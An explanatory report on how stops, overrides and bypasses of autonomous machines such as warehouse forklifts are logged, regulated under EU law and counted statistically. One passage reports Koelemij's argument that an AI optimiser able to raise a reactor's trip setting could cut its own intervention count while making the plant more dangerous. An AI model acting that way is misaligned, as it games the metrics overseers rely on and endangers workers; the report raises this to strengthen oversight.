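About nine in ten of the original stops are nuisance stops. The channel is wrong in only 1% of encounters, but harmless encounters are far more common than hazardous ones. The looser limit cuts total stops by 73% but misses five times as many hazards. The better planner makes the warehouse twice as safe but cuts stops by less than 5%. A manager who compared the two changes by total stops would choose the looser limit, even though the better planner is safer.

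A better sensor can reduce both kinds of error but may make the envelope act more often. Most current robots use laser scanners that cover a single horizontal plane and can miss a person who isn't standing upright, according to Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety*. A vehicle that gains three-dimensional sensing may stop for people it used to miss. The head of Sonair, which makes a three-dimensional sensor, told the magazine that the sensor would let factories shrink their safety zones and get more work out of their robots. The article includes no measurements to support this.

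### Replaying the log

Engineers can often tell the two interpretations apart by working out what would have happened without each stop. They recreate the situation just before the stop in a simulator and let the primary controller's original command through. This requires a log of the sensor readings, the machine's position and speed, the original command and the command the safety channel sent instead.

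Suppose the warehouse replays 110 stops. Without the stop, the vehicle would have hit something in ten cases. In 70, it would have passed at a comfortable distance, which suggests that the limit is too wide in those places. In another 22, the planner would have braked a fraction of a second later, so its braking point doesn't match the safety channel's. Reflections from plastic wrapping triggered the last eight. Each group needs a different repair, and loosening the limit is the obvious one only for the 70.

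Replaying a stop in a simulator gives a less certain result when a person was involved. A worker may have stepped back because the vehicle stopped, or might have stepped forward if it hadn't. The simulation has to include an assumption about how the worker would have moved, and a cautious assumption will count some nuisance stops as responses to real hazards.

The stops also include no hazards that the channel missed. To find those, engineers have to replay ordinary driving as well, preferably with recordings from a second sensor, because the scanner's log won't show a person the scanner never detected. Even then, real hazards are scarce. If a proposed looser limit would have caught all ten near-collisions, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. The replay therefore provides good evidence about the nuisance stops but much weaker evidence about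 whether removing them is safe.

### The German survey of bypassed machines

People who find an envelope too restrictive can also switch it off. The most detailed figures come from ordinary factory machines in Germany, where accident investigators kept finding deliberately disabled safeguards. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, studied the problem in metalworking firms for the HVBG, a federation of accident insurers that is now part of DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance.

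*Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) used two questionnaires. The first went to inspectors, company safety engineers and people on training courses, and 940 replied. On average, they estimated that people had bypassed nearly 37% of safeguards, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. The figure is an average of opinions, and nobody counted the safeguards. A press release from the insurers, still on the DGUV website, gave it as at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines, rather than of safeguards.

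For the second questionnaire, inspectors recorded 202 actual cases that they found on routine visits or heard about from staff. According to the full German report, available from DGUV, the average bypass took about 12 minutes, and about three quarters were done without making or buying a tool or key. In ten cases the manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a code or a key. Many of the machines were fairly new, with 58% built in 1995 or later.

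Time was the most common motive in the first questionnaire, where saving time, pressure to perform and higher output together made up 43% of the reasons people gave. Respondents to the second questionnaire also reported that safeguards often blocked the operator's view of the work. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly), they rated this restriction at 2.6 on average and interruptions to the process at 1.98. Unwanted stops were therefore probably not the main grievance in these workshops. However, most of the safeguards were guards with switches, and a robot with a laser scanner may annoy people in other ways.

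There had been 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents on some of the 202 machines. The report cautions that bypassing did not necessarily cause all of them, and there was no comparison group of similar machines with intact safeguards. Respondents to the first questionnaire attributed nearly a quarter of all work accidents to bypassing, but this was again an opinion. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that follows occupational risks, gives a later estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany.

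On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the hazard of the bypass at 2.53 and inspectors rated it at 4.23. The report attributes the gap to experience. Someone who has worked on a bypassed machine a thousand times without injury comes to believe that nothing will ever happen. A long run without accidents could mislead people about the safety of an autonomous machine in the same way.

### How ISO 14119 assesses the incentive

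An *interlock* is a device that prevents a machine from running dangerously under set conditions, usually while a guard is open. Designers choose interlocks under ISO 14119, whose third edition appeared in September 2024. The final draft of that edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines *defeat* as a reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that makes an interlock inoperative or bypasses it. These objects include coins, adhesive tape and spare keys. Designers therefore have to expect that someone will tape down a switch, rather than dismiss it as misuse.

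The standard includes a method that the insurers' research institute developed for estimating how tempting it will be to defeat a safeguard. DGUV's *MaSeM*, a web application for the same purpose, is based on the principle that the incentive depends on how much defeating the device would benefit the work. For each operating mode, the designer lists the tasks people perform on the machine, such as setting up, clearing faults and cleaning. The designer then asks whether a person can do each task with the safeguard working, and what the person would gain without it, such as speed, a better view or less walking.

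In a robot cell, boxes might jam 12 times a shift. Opening the gate, clearing the jam and restarting properly takes three minutes each time. If workers put a spare actuator in the gate switch, the control system registers the gate as closed, and clearing a jam takes 20 seconds. This bypass saves 32 minutes a shift, so workers have a strong incentive to use it, and a warning sign will probably not stop them.

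Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, an account by an interlock maker, describes a four-step process in the earlier edition. Designers first apply the basic rules for installing the device, then check whether a motive to defeat it remains. If it does, they try to remove the motive, for example with a slow-speed mode for clearing jams while the gate is open. If they can't, they make the device harder to bypass, perhaps by hiding the switch or using one that responds only to its own coded actuator. The order matters because a better switch alone leaves the operator with 12 jams and 32 minutes to make up.

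### Bad design or production pressure?

The trade magazine Manufacturing AUTOMATION argues that workers are rational and defeat a safeguard only when they have something to gain, so employers should find out why before blaming anyone. If so, frequent bypassing would show a fault in the design rather than in the workers.

The German evidence supports much of this. Where people had bypassed a safeguard for automatic running or for setting up, about 30 to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do the job without a bypass. *Machine safety* (2012), from the German safety-standards newsletter KANBrief, also traces much bypassing to machines that lack safe solutions for setting up and troubleshooting. If an operator has to watch a cutting tool to adjust it but can't see it through the guard, the problem is in the machine's design.

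But operators also gain from a bypass when the design is adequate and the production target is too high. In the 2006 report, managers tolerated the bypass in almost 60% of the 202 cases. When people had bypassed a safeguard for a particular task, they left it bypassed for automatic running in more than two thirds of cases, although in 90% of cases respondents thought the bypass could be undone quickly. A poor set-up mode explains why someone bypassed the guard to set up the machine, but not why the guard stayed bypassed afterwards.

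A later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, helps to separate the two causes. Its 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, estimated between 2020 and 2022 that 27.2% of machines had bypassed safeguards, 10% permanently and 17.2% temporarily. The estimate was 33% in companies where managers tolerated bypassing at least sometimes and 22.9% in companies where they did not. Tolerance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the second figure would then be close to zero. Permanent bypasses, which are the hardest to justify by the needs of a single task, were almost twice as common in the tolerant companies, at 10.9% against 5.7%.

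So the claim about design is about half right. Bypassing is common even under strict managers, probably partly because of design, and open tolerance adds to it. The survey can't establish exactly how much each contributes, because it recruited people through trade fairs, journals and social media, and staff under strict managers may be better at hiding their bypasses. DGUV also reports twice the "accident rate" in tolerant companies, 36.8% against 17.9%, but these figures appear to be the shares of respondents who knew of at least one accident from bypassing. They aren't adjusted for each company's number of machines or hours.

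Some researchers count management as one of the incentives. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* treats ordering, encouraging, tolerating or ignoring a bypass as a lack of management commitment, and includes this in a checklist for safety staff. A company could use such a list to investigate a machine. The machine's design is the likelier cause if operators bypass the same model at every site, but if they do so at only one, the company should examine that site's targets and supervisors.

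### What the surveys imply for robots

The newer survey does not show whether bypassing fell after 2006, because it covered machines in many industries, while the earlier study covered safeguards in metalworking. The newer survey put bypassing at 39.6% of machines in wood and metal processing. More than half of the respondents believed that bypassing had declined over the previous decade, and 18.5% believed it had increased.

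Neither survey gives separate figures for mobile robots or collaborative cells, so any estimate for them has to be indirect. These machines often rely on scanners and other sensors rather than gates, and people seem to bypass sensors less, perhaps because a scanner doesn't block anyone's view. In the later survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people defeated movable guards frequently or permanently, compared with 14.9% for protective devices such as light barriers.

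A robot's envelope, however, is partly software. A technician can shrink a protective field or raise a speed limit without leaving tape on a switch, and according to the 2006 report, inspectors probably noticed visible tampering more easily than software changes. The robot's configuration log could be better evidence than a survey if it records every change to a safety setting and who made it.

### Authorised bypasses

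People in process plants sometimes have good reason to bypass a safeguard. For example, a pump may have a trip that shuts it down when the flow is too low. The flow is always zero before the pump starts, so someone has to suspend the trip for the first few seconds or the pump will never run.

Plants control bypasses with a permit. The person requesting the bypass writes down which device it affects, why they need it, what will protect the process in the meantime and when it will end. Someone with the authority to refuse approves the request, each shift tells the next about the bypass, and staff test the safeguard after restoring it. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, advises staff to confirm why the device is there and to review its bypass as they would any other process change. CCPS, the institute's centre for process safety,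 recommends choosing safeguards that don't need bypassing at start-up. Where that isn't possible, it recommends automating the bypass, with a timer that restores the interlock after a set period.

The log should record how long each bypass lasts as well as how many there are. Suppose one plant bypasses a shutdown 20 times in a year for 15 minutes each, and another bypasses it once for 30 days. The first plant is unprotected for five hours and the second for 720. If the shutdown has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01 and demands are equally likely at any time, the chance that it fails to act when needed stays near 1% at the first plant and rises to about 9% at the second. Temporary measures, such as an extra operator watching the pressure, would reduce that figure, and bypasses during a risky start-up would increase it.

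A disabled safeguard records no interventions, so a plant should also divide its intervention count by the hours the safeguard was working.

Sinclair Koelemij, a consultant in process automation, argues that AI systems should have no power to change trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass independent safeguards (Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*). His reason is that process safety assumes every operator, controller and program can eventually be wrong. Such power would also make intervention counts misleading, because an optimiser that could raise the reactor's trip from 14 to 15 bar would reduce its own count while making the reactor more dangerous. NVIDIA's forklift design gives a program a limited version of this power by letting it mute the onboard protection inside a trailer. A site that uses the design should log the length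 of each muting, just as it would for a technician's bypass.

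## What is recorded when a person takes over, and what does the law require?

Engineers can replay a safety envelope intervention from sensor readings and commands alone, but they also need facts that only people can supply to judge an operator override, such as what the operator saw and why they acted.

The invented record below contains roughly what a later reviewer would need. A supervisor at a desk is watching several autonomous warehouse forklifts through ceiling cameras and stops one.

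| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2027, 14:32:08.4 |
| Started by | Supervisor, on her own initiative; no earlier alert from the forklift |
| Machine state | Forklift 7, automatic mode, 1.6 m/s, carrying 640 kg |
| Planned action | Turn left into aisle 12 without slowing |
| Software | Planner 4.2.1; safety software 2.0.3; scanner field settings of 24 February |
| Envelope status | Active, not muted; protective field clear; no intervention |
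| Operating conditions | Dry floor, normal light, pallets stacked at the corner |
| Person's action | Remote stop |
| Reason | Code: "person in path". Comment: "Picker kneeling just round the corner" |
| Duration | 6 min 20 s until restart |
| Outcome | No contact, no damage |
| Review, 5 March | Replay predicts a collision at about 0.9 m/s; override probably justified |

The review depends on most of the other entries. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the forklift needs 0.80 metres to stop from 1.6 metres per second. In the replay, the stacked pallets hide the picker from the scanner until he is 0.6 metres away, so the forklift is still moving at about 0.9 metres per second when it reaches him. Without a record of the speed, the planned turn and the scanner's state, the reviewer would know only that the supervisor had stopped a forklift whose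 path looked clear.

The clocks also have to agree. If the planner's clock runs half a second behind the scanner's, a reviewer who combines the two logs will misplace the forklift by 0.8 metres, equal to its stopping distance.

The "started by" field determines how the event is classified. If the supervisor had pressed the same button in response to an alert from the forklift, the event would count as an assistance request. The system therefore has to log alerts as well as button presses. It also needs separate entries for the planner, the safety software and the scanner settings, because a technician can change the scanner's protective field without installing new software.

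Staff should add the review as a new, dated entry and leave the original unchanged. If someone edits the supervisor's comment after watching the replay, nobody can later tell whether she saw the picker at the time or learned about him afterwards.

### Gaps in the log

Even a well-designed form records only what a person or program counts as an intervention. People also correct machines in other ways, and the following examples, mostly invented, show how easily a log can miss those corrections.

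In a chemical plant, an optimising program proposes running a reactor at 182°C. The operator thinks that is too hot and caps the temperature at 179°C. This is an override, because the operator has changed the program's decision, but the log shows no takeover since the program stays in automatic mode for the whole shift. The plant's computers have probably stored the new cap. To find such overrides, engineers have to compare each cap with the value the program proposed.

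Workers may also rearrange their own work to suit the machine. Suppose the forklifts keep stopping for trolleys near aisle 12, so the pickers start parking their trolleys elsewhere and waiting for each forklift to pass. The forklifts then stop less often, but only because the pickers have taken over part of the forklifts' job. No sensor on the forklift measures this change, so a manager has to watch the work or ask the pickers.

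Spoken warnings leave little record. Workers on the ground spotted the stray drill rig in Western Australia and called the control room, but a log of commands to the rig would not have included their call. If they had only shouted to a colleague to stand back, the rig's log would have shown no human intervention.

Other events are recorded in the wrong system. For example, when a forklift freezes in front of reflective wrapping, a technician may restart it and book ten minutes of maintenance. The event is then missing from the intervention log, and if the site subtracts maintenance from operating hours, the ten minutes are also excluded from its exposure hours. Staff can recover many such cases by matching maintenance bookings against the forklift's position and power records.

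Reason codes can be unreliable because a supervisor watching several vehicles may pick the first plausible code on the list. Within a month, "person in path" may also cover trolleys, puddles and forklifts. A site can check for this by changing the order of the codes on half of its screens. If the most common reason changes with the order, the codes partly reflect habit. A supervisor who expects criticism for an unnecessary stop may also choose a code that makes it sound necessary.

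Most of these gaps cause overrides to be undercounted, and they are larger at some sites than at others. A warehouse that logs carefully can therefore appear to have worse forklifts than one that doesn't. This distortion is already in the count before anyone divides it by exposure to get a rate.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

European law will soon require manufacturers to build in some record-keeping, though for a different purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers the design and construction of machines sold or put into service in the EU, including industrial robots and autonomous forklifts, but not road vehicles covered by their own approval law. There is no transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026),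 a briefing by the law firm Gowling WLG.

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III sets out technical requirements for control systems. Some apply only to machines that can work at different levels of autonomy and whose behaviour or logic is at least partly "self-evolving". The control system of such a machine must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". This is close to legally requiring a safety envelope, except that it covers tasks as well as movements.

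The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even as part of the machine's learning. A forklift may therefore learn a shorter route to the loading dock, but it may not raise its own speed limit near people. This rule gives some legal support to Koelemij's objection to AI systems that can alter trip settings. It would have helped less with the drill rig, because the rig's boundary was wrong from the start.

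Section 1.2.1 also requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct a self-evolving machine in order to maintain its inherent safety. It does not specify who makes the correction or how. A supervisor stopping the machine might count, or an engineer restoring an earlier version of the software. Most machines must have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode, so the separate duty to allow correction presumably requires more than a stop button. Manufacturers must make correction possible, but they don't have to record how often anyone uses it.

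Annex III does require three kinds of record.

| Record | Machines | Content | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of changes | All | Interventions in the software, and modifications of it or its configuration | No period given |
| Tracing log | All | Data on "an intervention", and versions of safety software uploaded after sale or first use | Five years after the upload |
| Decision record | Self-evolving, with varying levels of autonomy | How software-based safety systems reached safety-related decisions | One year after collection |

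The tracing log requirement probably doesn't cover overrides. The five years run from the upload of software, and a supervisor who stops a forklift doesn't upload any. Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, uses "intervention" for access to a machine's software or hardware, whether "legitimate or illegitimate". According to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a web page from IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, the European Commission's new guidance also treats the tracing log under that heading, alongside cybersecurity. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it supports this narrower reading.

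On that reading, the law requires evidence to be collected when a technician shrinks a forklift's protective field, but not when a supervisor stops the forklift. This evidence is still useful, because the German surveys of bypassing had to rely largely on estimates. New machines in the EU will have to collect evidence of changes made in software, although section 1.1.9 does not expressly require them to identify the person responsible.

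The decision record could explain why a safety system failed to act. If a camera and a neural network had been guarding the forklift in the example instead of a laser scanner, the record might show that the network classified the corner as empty at 14:32:08. Without that record, an investigator might be unable to tell a missed detection from a brake fault. The manufacturer would have to ensure that the data survived until 3 March 2028, which is long enough for most accident investigations but perhaps not for a lawsuit.

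The forklift may not fall under this rule, however, because the regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether one that the manufacturer trained and then froze before delivery does. Gowling WLG's briefing supports both readings. It describes the limits as applying however a machine's behaviour "evolves during operation", which suggests continued learning. But it also concludes that any machine using machine learning for safety functions will need certification by a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products against EU law. The Commission's guidance may settle the matter, but IBF Solutions reports that in October 2026 the editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions.

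Both the tracing log and the decision record exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The European Union does not require manufacturers to publish them or to give them to customers, workers or researchers. These provisions also do not require anyone to calculate an override rate, count exposure or record why a person took over. A company that wants the forklift record above has to design and keep it on its own initiative.

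### Supervising mobile machines

The Machinery Regulation has further rules for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines that can carry out their essential safety functions in their travel and work area without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, these machines must have a *supervisory function*, a remote link through which a person receives information and gives limited orders. The machine must be unable to operate when this function is not active.

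The supervisor may use the function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. She could use it to stop the forklift before the corner, but not to send it down a different aisle. A log of the supervisory function will therefore contain mostly stops and restarts, and few cases of a person replacing the machine's plan with a better one. The machine must also keep performing its own safety functions while following her orders. If she restarts the forklift too early and the scanner then detects the picker, the safety channel should stop it again, and the log should link her restart to the envelope intervention that followed.

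The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need her intervention. The better a forklift detects these situations, the more often it will alert her before she stops it, and the more of her stops will count as assistance requests instead of overrides. The remaining overrides will be cases the forklift failed to detect, like the picker behind the pallets, and unnecessary stops.

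The function must allow remote orders only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. This condition makes sense for starting a forklift, but read literally, it also applies to stopping one. A supervisor whose camera failed would then lose her remote stop when she had most reason to use it. Legislators probably meant to prevent blind restarts. The Commission could clarify this in its explanatory notes on autonomous mobile machines, but those are also unfinished.

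### Taking machinery out of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a second set of duties. It classes certain AI systems as high-risk, including some that act as safety components in machines. Their makers must meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping and human oversight. Legislators changed the plan before those duties began to apply to machinery.

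*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moves the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, a list of product laws. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A, but most of them do not apply directly to machinery under Section B, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley.

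The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by the legislators. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the wording. The new rules must reflect the relevant requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act and in four other articles, provide a consistent level of protection, and apply by 2 August 2028.

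This transfer could matter more for intervention records than anything now in the Machinery Regulation. Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act requires automatic event logs and human oversight, including people's ability to override a system's output. Two of the other articles on the list cover keeping logs and reporting serious incidents. The list omits Article 26, which requires employers that use high-risk AI to keep the logs under their control and to inform workers' representatives before they introduce the system. Article 26 is probably missing because the Machinery Regulation focuses on the people who make and sell machines, but its absence means that the transfer may improve what a forklift can record without giving anyone at the warehouse a new right to see it.

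Supporters of the change want to avoid regulating the same machine twice. A forklift with an AI system that detects people would have fallen under both laws. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. The argument has some merit, because a notified body would have to examine much the same tests of the detection system under either law, and two bodies might reach different conclusions.

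The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) disagrees in an article for Social Europe. It describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but afterwards neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record that could show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The ETUC fears that the transfer will weaken the safeguards. It also argues that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication.

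The Omnibus lends some support to that last point. Its fifth recital, part of the explanatory introduction, describes a milder solution for other products, under which the Commission may limit individual AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection. Legislators could have left machinery under that arrangement, which would have avoided many duplicate duties and kept the rest in force. Manufacturers would, however, have had to wait for the Commission to decide which duties were duplicates.

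The ETUC is less convincing when it says machinery has lost an existing regime, because the duties had not yet started. According to Cooley, the high-risk duties for AI in machinery and similar products were due to start on 2 August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028 for these products generally. Workers have therefore lost a year of planned protection and some certainty about what it will contain. The ETUC also claims that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. Section 1.2.1 does not cover the quality of training data, but the decision record it requires might well cover the failure in the ETUC's own example, if the braking system counted as self-evolving. The ETUC's complaint about access still holds, because that section gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see the record.

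Until new standards exist, manufacturers may follow standards written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that their machines meet the corresponding machinery requirements. The ETUC replies that a standard can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one. The AI Act standards are also late, which the European Union gives as one of the reasons for the Omnibus.

The ETUC's other worry is the definition of a safety component, which the Omnibus narrows. An AI system now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it serves only purposes such as convenience, automation or better performance. Emergency braking meant to prevent collisions seems to clearly meet this definition. A route planner is a harder case, because its maker can describe it as automation even though it decides how fast a forklift approaches a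 corner. Cooley's summary suggests that such a system escapes the high-risk duties only if its failure would not endanger anyone, and a planner might not pass that test. Whether it does matters for override records, because when a supervisor overrides the system, the decision overridden is usually the planner's.

The ETUC reports that the Commission has started work on the amendment, but as of autumn 2026 it does not appear to have published a draft. Once the Commission adopts an act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have two months to object and can extend that period by another two. To meet the deadline comfortably, the Commission would need to adopt the rules by spring 2028, and manufacturers would then have only a few months to build the required logs into their machines.

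## How is an override rate calculated, and how much can it prove?

With $N$ operator overrides and exposure $E$, the override rate $r$ is:

$$r = \frac{N}{E}$$

The override count and the hours it is divided by must cover the same operation. Suppose a warehouse's forklifts work for 1,000 hours in a month, but people drive them for 300 of those hours. Nobody can override a machine that a person is already driving, so 14 overrides in the other 700 hours give a rate of 20 per thousand hours. Dividing by all 1,000 hours would give 14, which understates the rate by 30%.

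### Hours, kilometres, pallets or decisions

The choice of exposure can change the result even when the count is right. This invented log covers two months at the same warehouse.

| | March | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| Kilometres driven | 4,000 | 5,000 | +25% |
| Pallets moved | 20,000 | 30,000 | +50% |
| Operator overrides | 20 | 25 | +25% |
| Hours under manual control after an override | 2 | 5 | +150% |
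| **Overrides per 1,000 hours** | 20 | 25 | +25% |
| **Overrides per 1,000 km** | 5.0 | 5.0 | none |
| **Overrides per 10,000 pallets** | 10.0 | 8.3 | −17% |
| **Share of time under manual control** | 0.2% | 0.5% | +150% |

The forklifts waited less in April and made shorter trips, so they moved more pallets in the same number of hours. Overrides per pallet fell by a sixth while overrides per hour rose by a quarter, so a vendor could accurately report a fall and a union a rise.

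The best denominator depends on what the manager wants to know. Overrides per hour help the manager decide how many supervisors to employ, and overrides per pallet help estimate what each pallet costs to move. To judge the forklifts, the manager needs a denominator that grows in proportion to the opportunities for something to go wrong. If most overrides happen where aisles cross, the number of times forklifts pass through those crossings would be a better denominator than any in the table.

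The number of decisions is the easiest denominator to inflate. A program that proposes new settings for a cooling plant every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If the operator changes six of them, the override rate is 2.1%. If engineers make the program propose settings every minute and the operator still makes six changes a day, the rate drops to 0.4%.

Large denominators can also make frequent events sound rare. Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots, which unload boxes from trailers and containers, now handle about 800,000 boxes a week (Robotics & Automation News, *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*, 2026). If people had to step in once every 10,000 boxes, they would do so about 80 times a week across the fleet.

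An override rate also depends on how a company counts hours. Figure 03, a humanoid robot that BMW is testing at its factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, can work for four to five hours before another robot takes over while it charges, according to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*. Two robots that alternate through a ten-hour day provide ten hours of work. A company that counted both robots for the whole day would record 20 robot-hours and halve its override rate.

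Companies can avoid most of these problems by publishing the raw override count with several measures of exposure, and choosing the main measure before they see the results.

### The share of time with an intervention

Researchers who test robots often measure how much of the time an intervention lasts instead of how many there are. In their 2026 survey of robots that handle objects, Kim and colleagues define a general *intervention rate* as:

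$$\rho = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test runs, and each $s$ is the share of time steps in one run during which an intervention was active. A robot that stopped for 10 of the 100 steps in one run and for none in the next would score 5%.

A robot that stops ten times for one step each gets the same score as one that stops once for ten steps, although the ten short stops may disrupt a supervisor's work much more. The definition also covers "stopping or requesting help", so the score can combine envelope interventions with assistance requests and is not strictly an override rate.

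Kim and colleagues advise researchers to report the specification of the detector that triggers interventions and its *calibration set*, the data used to tune it. A typical detector gives each moment a failure score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the robot ask for help less often without improving how it handles objects. Some of the missing requests may have been necessary, so the survey pairs the intervention rate with the success rate of the same runs.

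The calibration set matters because a threshold that works in one place may not work in another. Engineers might choose a threshold that triggers an alarm in 5% of successful laboratory runs. In a factory with different lighting, the same threshold might trigger an alarm in 20% of successful runs. Someone reading only the intervention rate would conclude that the robot had become less capable.

When people decide whether to intervene, they replace the detector. A useful report would therefore include how many machines each supervisor watches and when they have been told to stop one.

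### How much a count varies by chance

Even if nothing about a machine or its work changes, the number of overrides will differ from month to month. The simplest model of this variation is the *Poisson distribution*, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate. If the true rate is $\lambda$ and the exposure is $E$, the expected count is $\mu = \lambda E$, and the probability of seeing exactly $k$ events is:

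$$P(N = k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

The standard deviation of the count, which measures its typical spread, is $\sqrt{\mu}$. If a site expects 20 overrides in 1,000 hours, the standard deviation is about 4.5, and roughly 95% of 1,000-hour periods will have between 12 and 29 overrides.

Site operators know the count and want to estimate the rate. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in at least 95% of repeated observations. For 20 overrides in 1,000 hours, the interval is about 12 to 31 overrides per 1,000 hours.

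Suppose there are 32 overrides in the next 1,000 hours, up from 20. This 60% increase is weak evidence that the true rate changed. If the rate had stayed the same, each of the 52 overrides would have been equally likely to fall in either period, and a split at least as uneven as 20 and 32 would occur about one time in eight. The true rate could plausibly have fallen by about 10% or almost tripled. The April increase from 20 to 25 in the forklift log is even weaker evidence of a change.

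The same difference in rates is much more convincing with more hours of exposure. With 4,000 hours in each period, the counts would be 80 and 128, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 1,000.

### Control charts

A manager who checks the count every month needs a rule for deciding when to investigate. Factories have long used *control charts* for this purpose. The chart shows each new count against limits set three standard deviations above and below the expected count. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015), a set of course slides, gives the limits for Poisson counts:

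$$\mu \pm 3\sqrt{\mu}$$

With a mean of 20, the upper limit is about 33.4 and the lower limit is about 6.6. A month with 32 overrides would therefore not trigger an investigation, but a month with 34 would. The mean should come from a long run of earlier data, because a single month with 20 overrides is a poor guide to it.

When exposure varies, SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for c and u Control Charts* recommends a *u chart*, which plots rates. The limits are $\lambda \pm 3\sqrt{\lambda/k}$, where $\lambda$ is the usual rate per unit of exposure and $k$ is the number of units. If the usual rate is 20 per thousand hours and the forklifts work 2,500 hours in a quarter, $k$ is 2.5 and the upper limit is 28.5 per thousand hours. A rate of 32 would be within the limits after 1,000 hours but above the upper limit after 2,500.

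Limits this wide keep false alarms rare. Lecture notes from Auburn University put the rate at about 27 in 10,000 samples if the chart's assumptions roughly hold. A site with one monthly chart would wait about 30 years for a false alarm, but a company with 50 such charts should expect one or two a year.

The disadvantage is that real changes can go unnoticed for a while. If the true rate rose permanently from 20 to 32, the monthly figure would cross the upper limit in only about two months out of five. A month without an alarm is therefore poor evidence that nothing has changed.

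Charts are even less sensitive when overrides are rare. The Iowa State slides include 20 artificial counts generated with a mean of 2. They range from 0 to 5, although the underlying rate never changes. The upper limit is 6.24, and there is no lower limit because the formula gives a negative number, so no improvement could trigger an alarm. The lower limit rises above zero only when the expected count exceeds nine.

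For rare events, JMP's *Control Charts for Attribute Data* describes charting the time between events instead of the count. If a site averages one override every 40 days, a monthly chart of overrides would show mostly zeros and ones. If the gaps shrink to six days and then four, a chart of the gaps can show the change before the month ends.

### When the Poisson model fails

According to SPC for Excel, these charts require counts that are independent of one another and proportional to the exposure. Override counts often meet neither condition.

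Overrides are not independent when one problem causes several of them. Suppose a roll of reflective wrapping lies in an aisle all afternoon, and the supervisor stops four forklifts before anyone removes it. If overrides always arrived in groups of four, a month with 20 overrides would contain only five independent incidents. The standard deviation would be about 8.9 instead of 4.5, and the upper limit on the chart would rise from 33 to about 47, so a month with 32 overrides would be quite ordinary.

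An override rate can change even if the machine stays the same. If one supervisor stops forklifts three times as often as another, the monthly count will depend on who was on duty. Changes in the mix of work can also move the rate.

The second condition fails when overrides are concentrated in part of the exposure. If most of them happen in the first few minutes after a machine starts, a site with ten-hour shifts will have about half the hourly rate of a site with five-hour shifts. Starts would then be a better denominator than hours.

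A simple way to check the Poisson model is to compare the variance of the monthly counts (the square of the standard deviation) with their mean, since the two should be about equal under the model. If the mean is 20 and the variance is 80, the usual limits are far too narrow. The site can then calculate new limits from the observed variance or count each group of related overrides as one incident.

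### Figure's robots at BMW

A trial at BMW's Spartanburg factory shows how hard it can be to find the numbers needed to calculate an override rate. In 2025, Figure AI, a Californian robotics company, used its Figure 02 humanoid robots to load sheet-metal parts onto a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists three performance measures. The robot had to complete a cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. It had to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of the cycles in each shift. The third measure was interventions, the "number of times a human must pause or reset the robot", with a goal of zero per shift.

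That definition combines operator overrides with assistance requests, because a technician may reset the robot after it signals for help. The word "must" also requires someone to judge whether a cautious pause was necessary.

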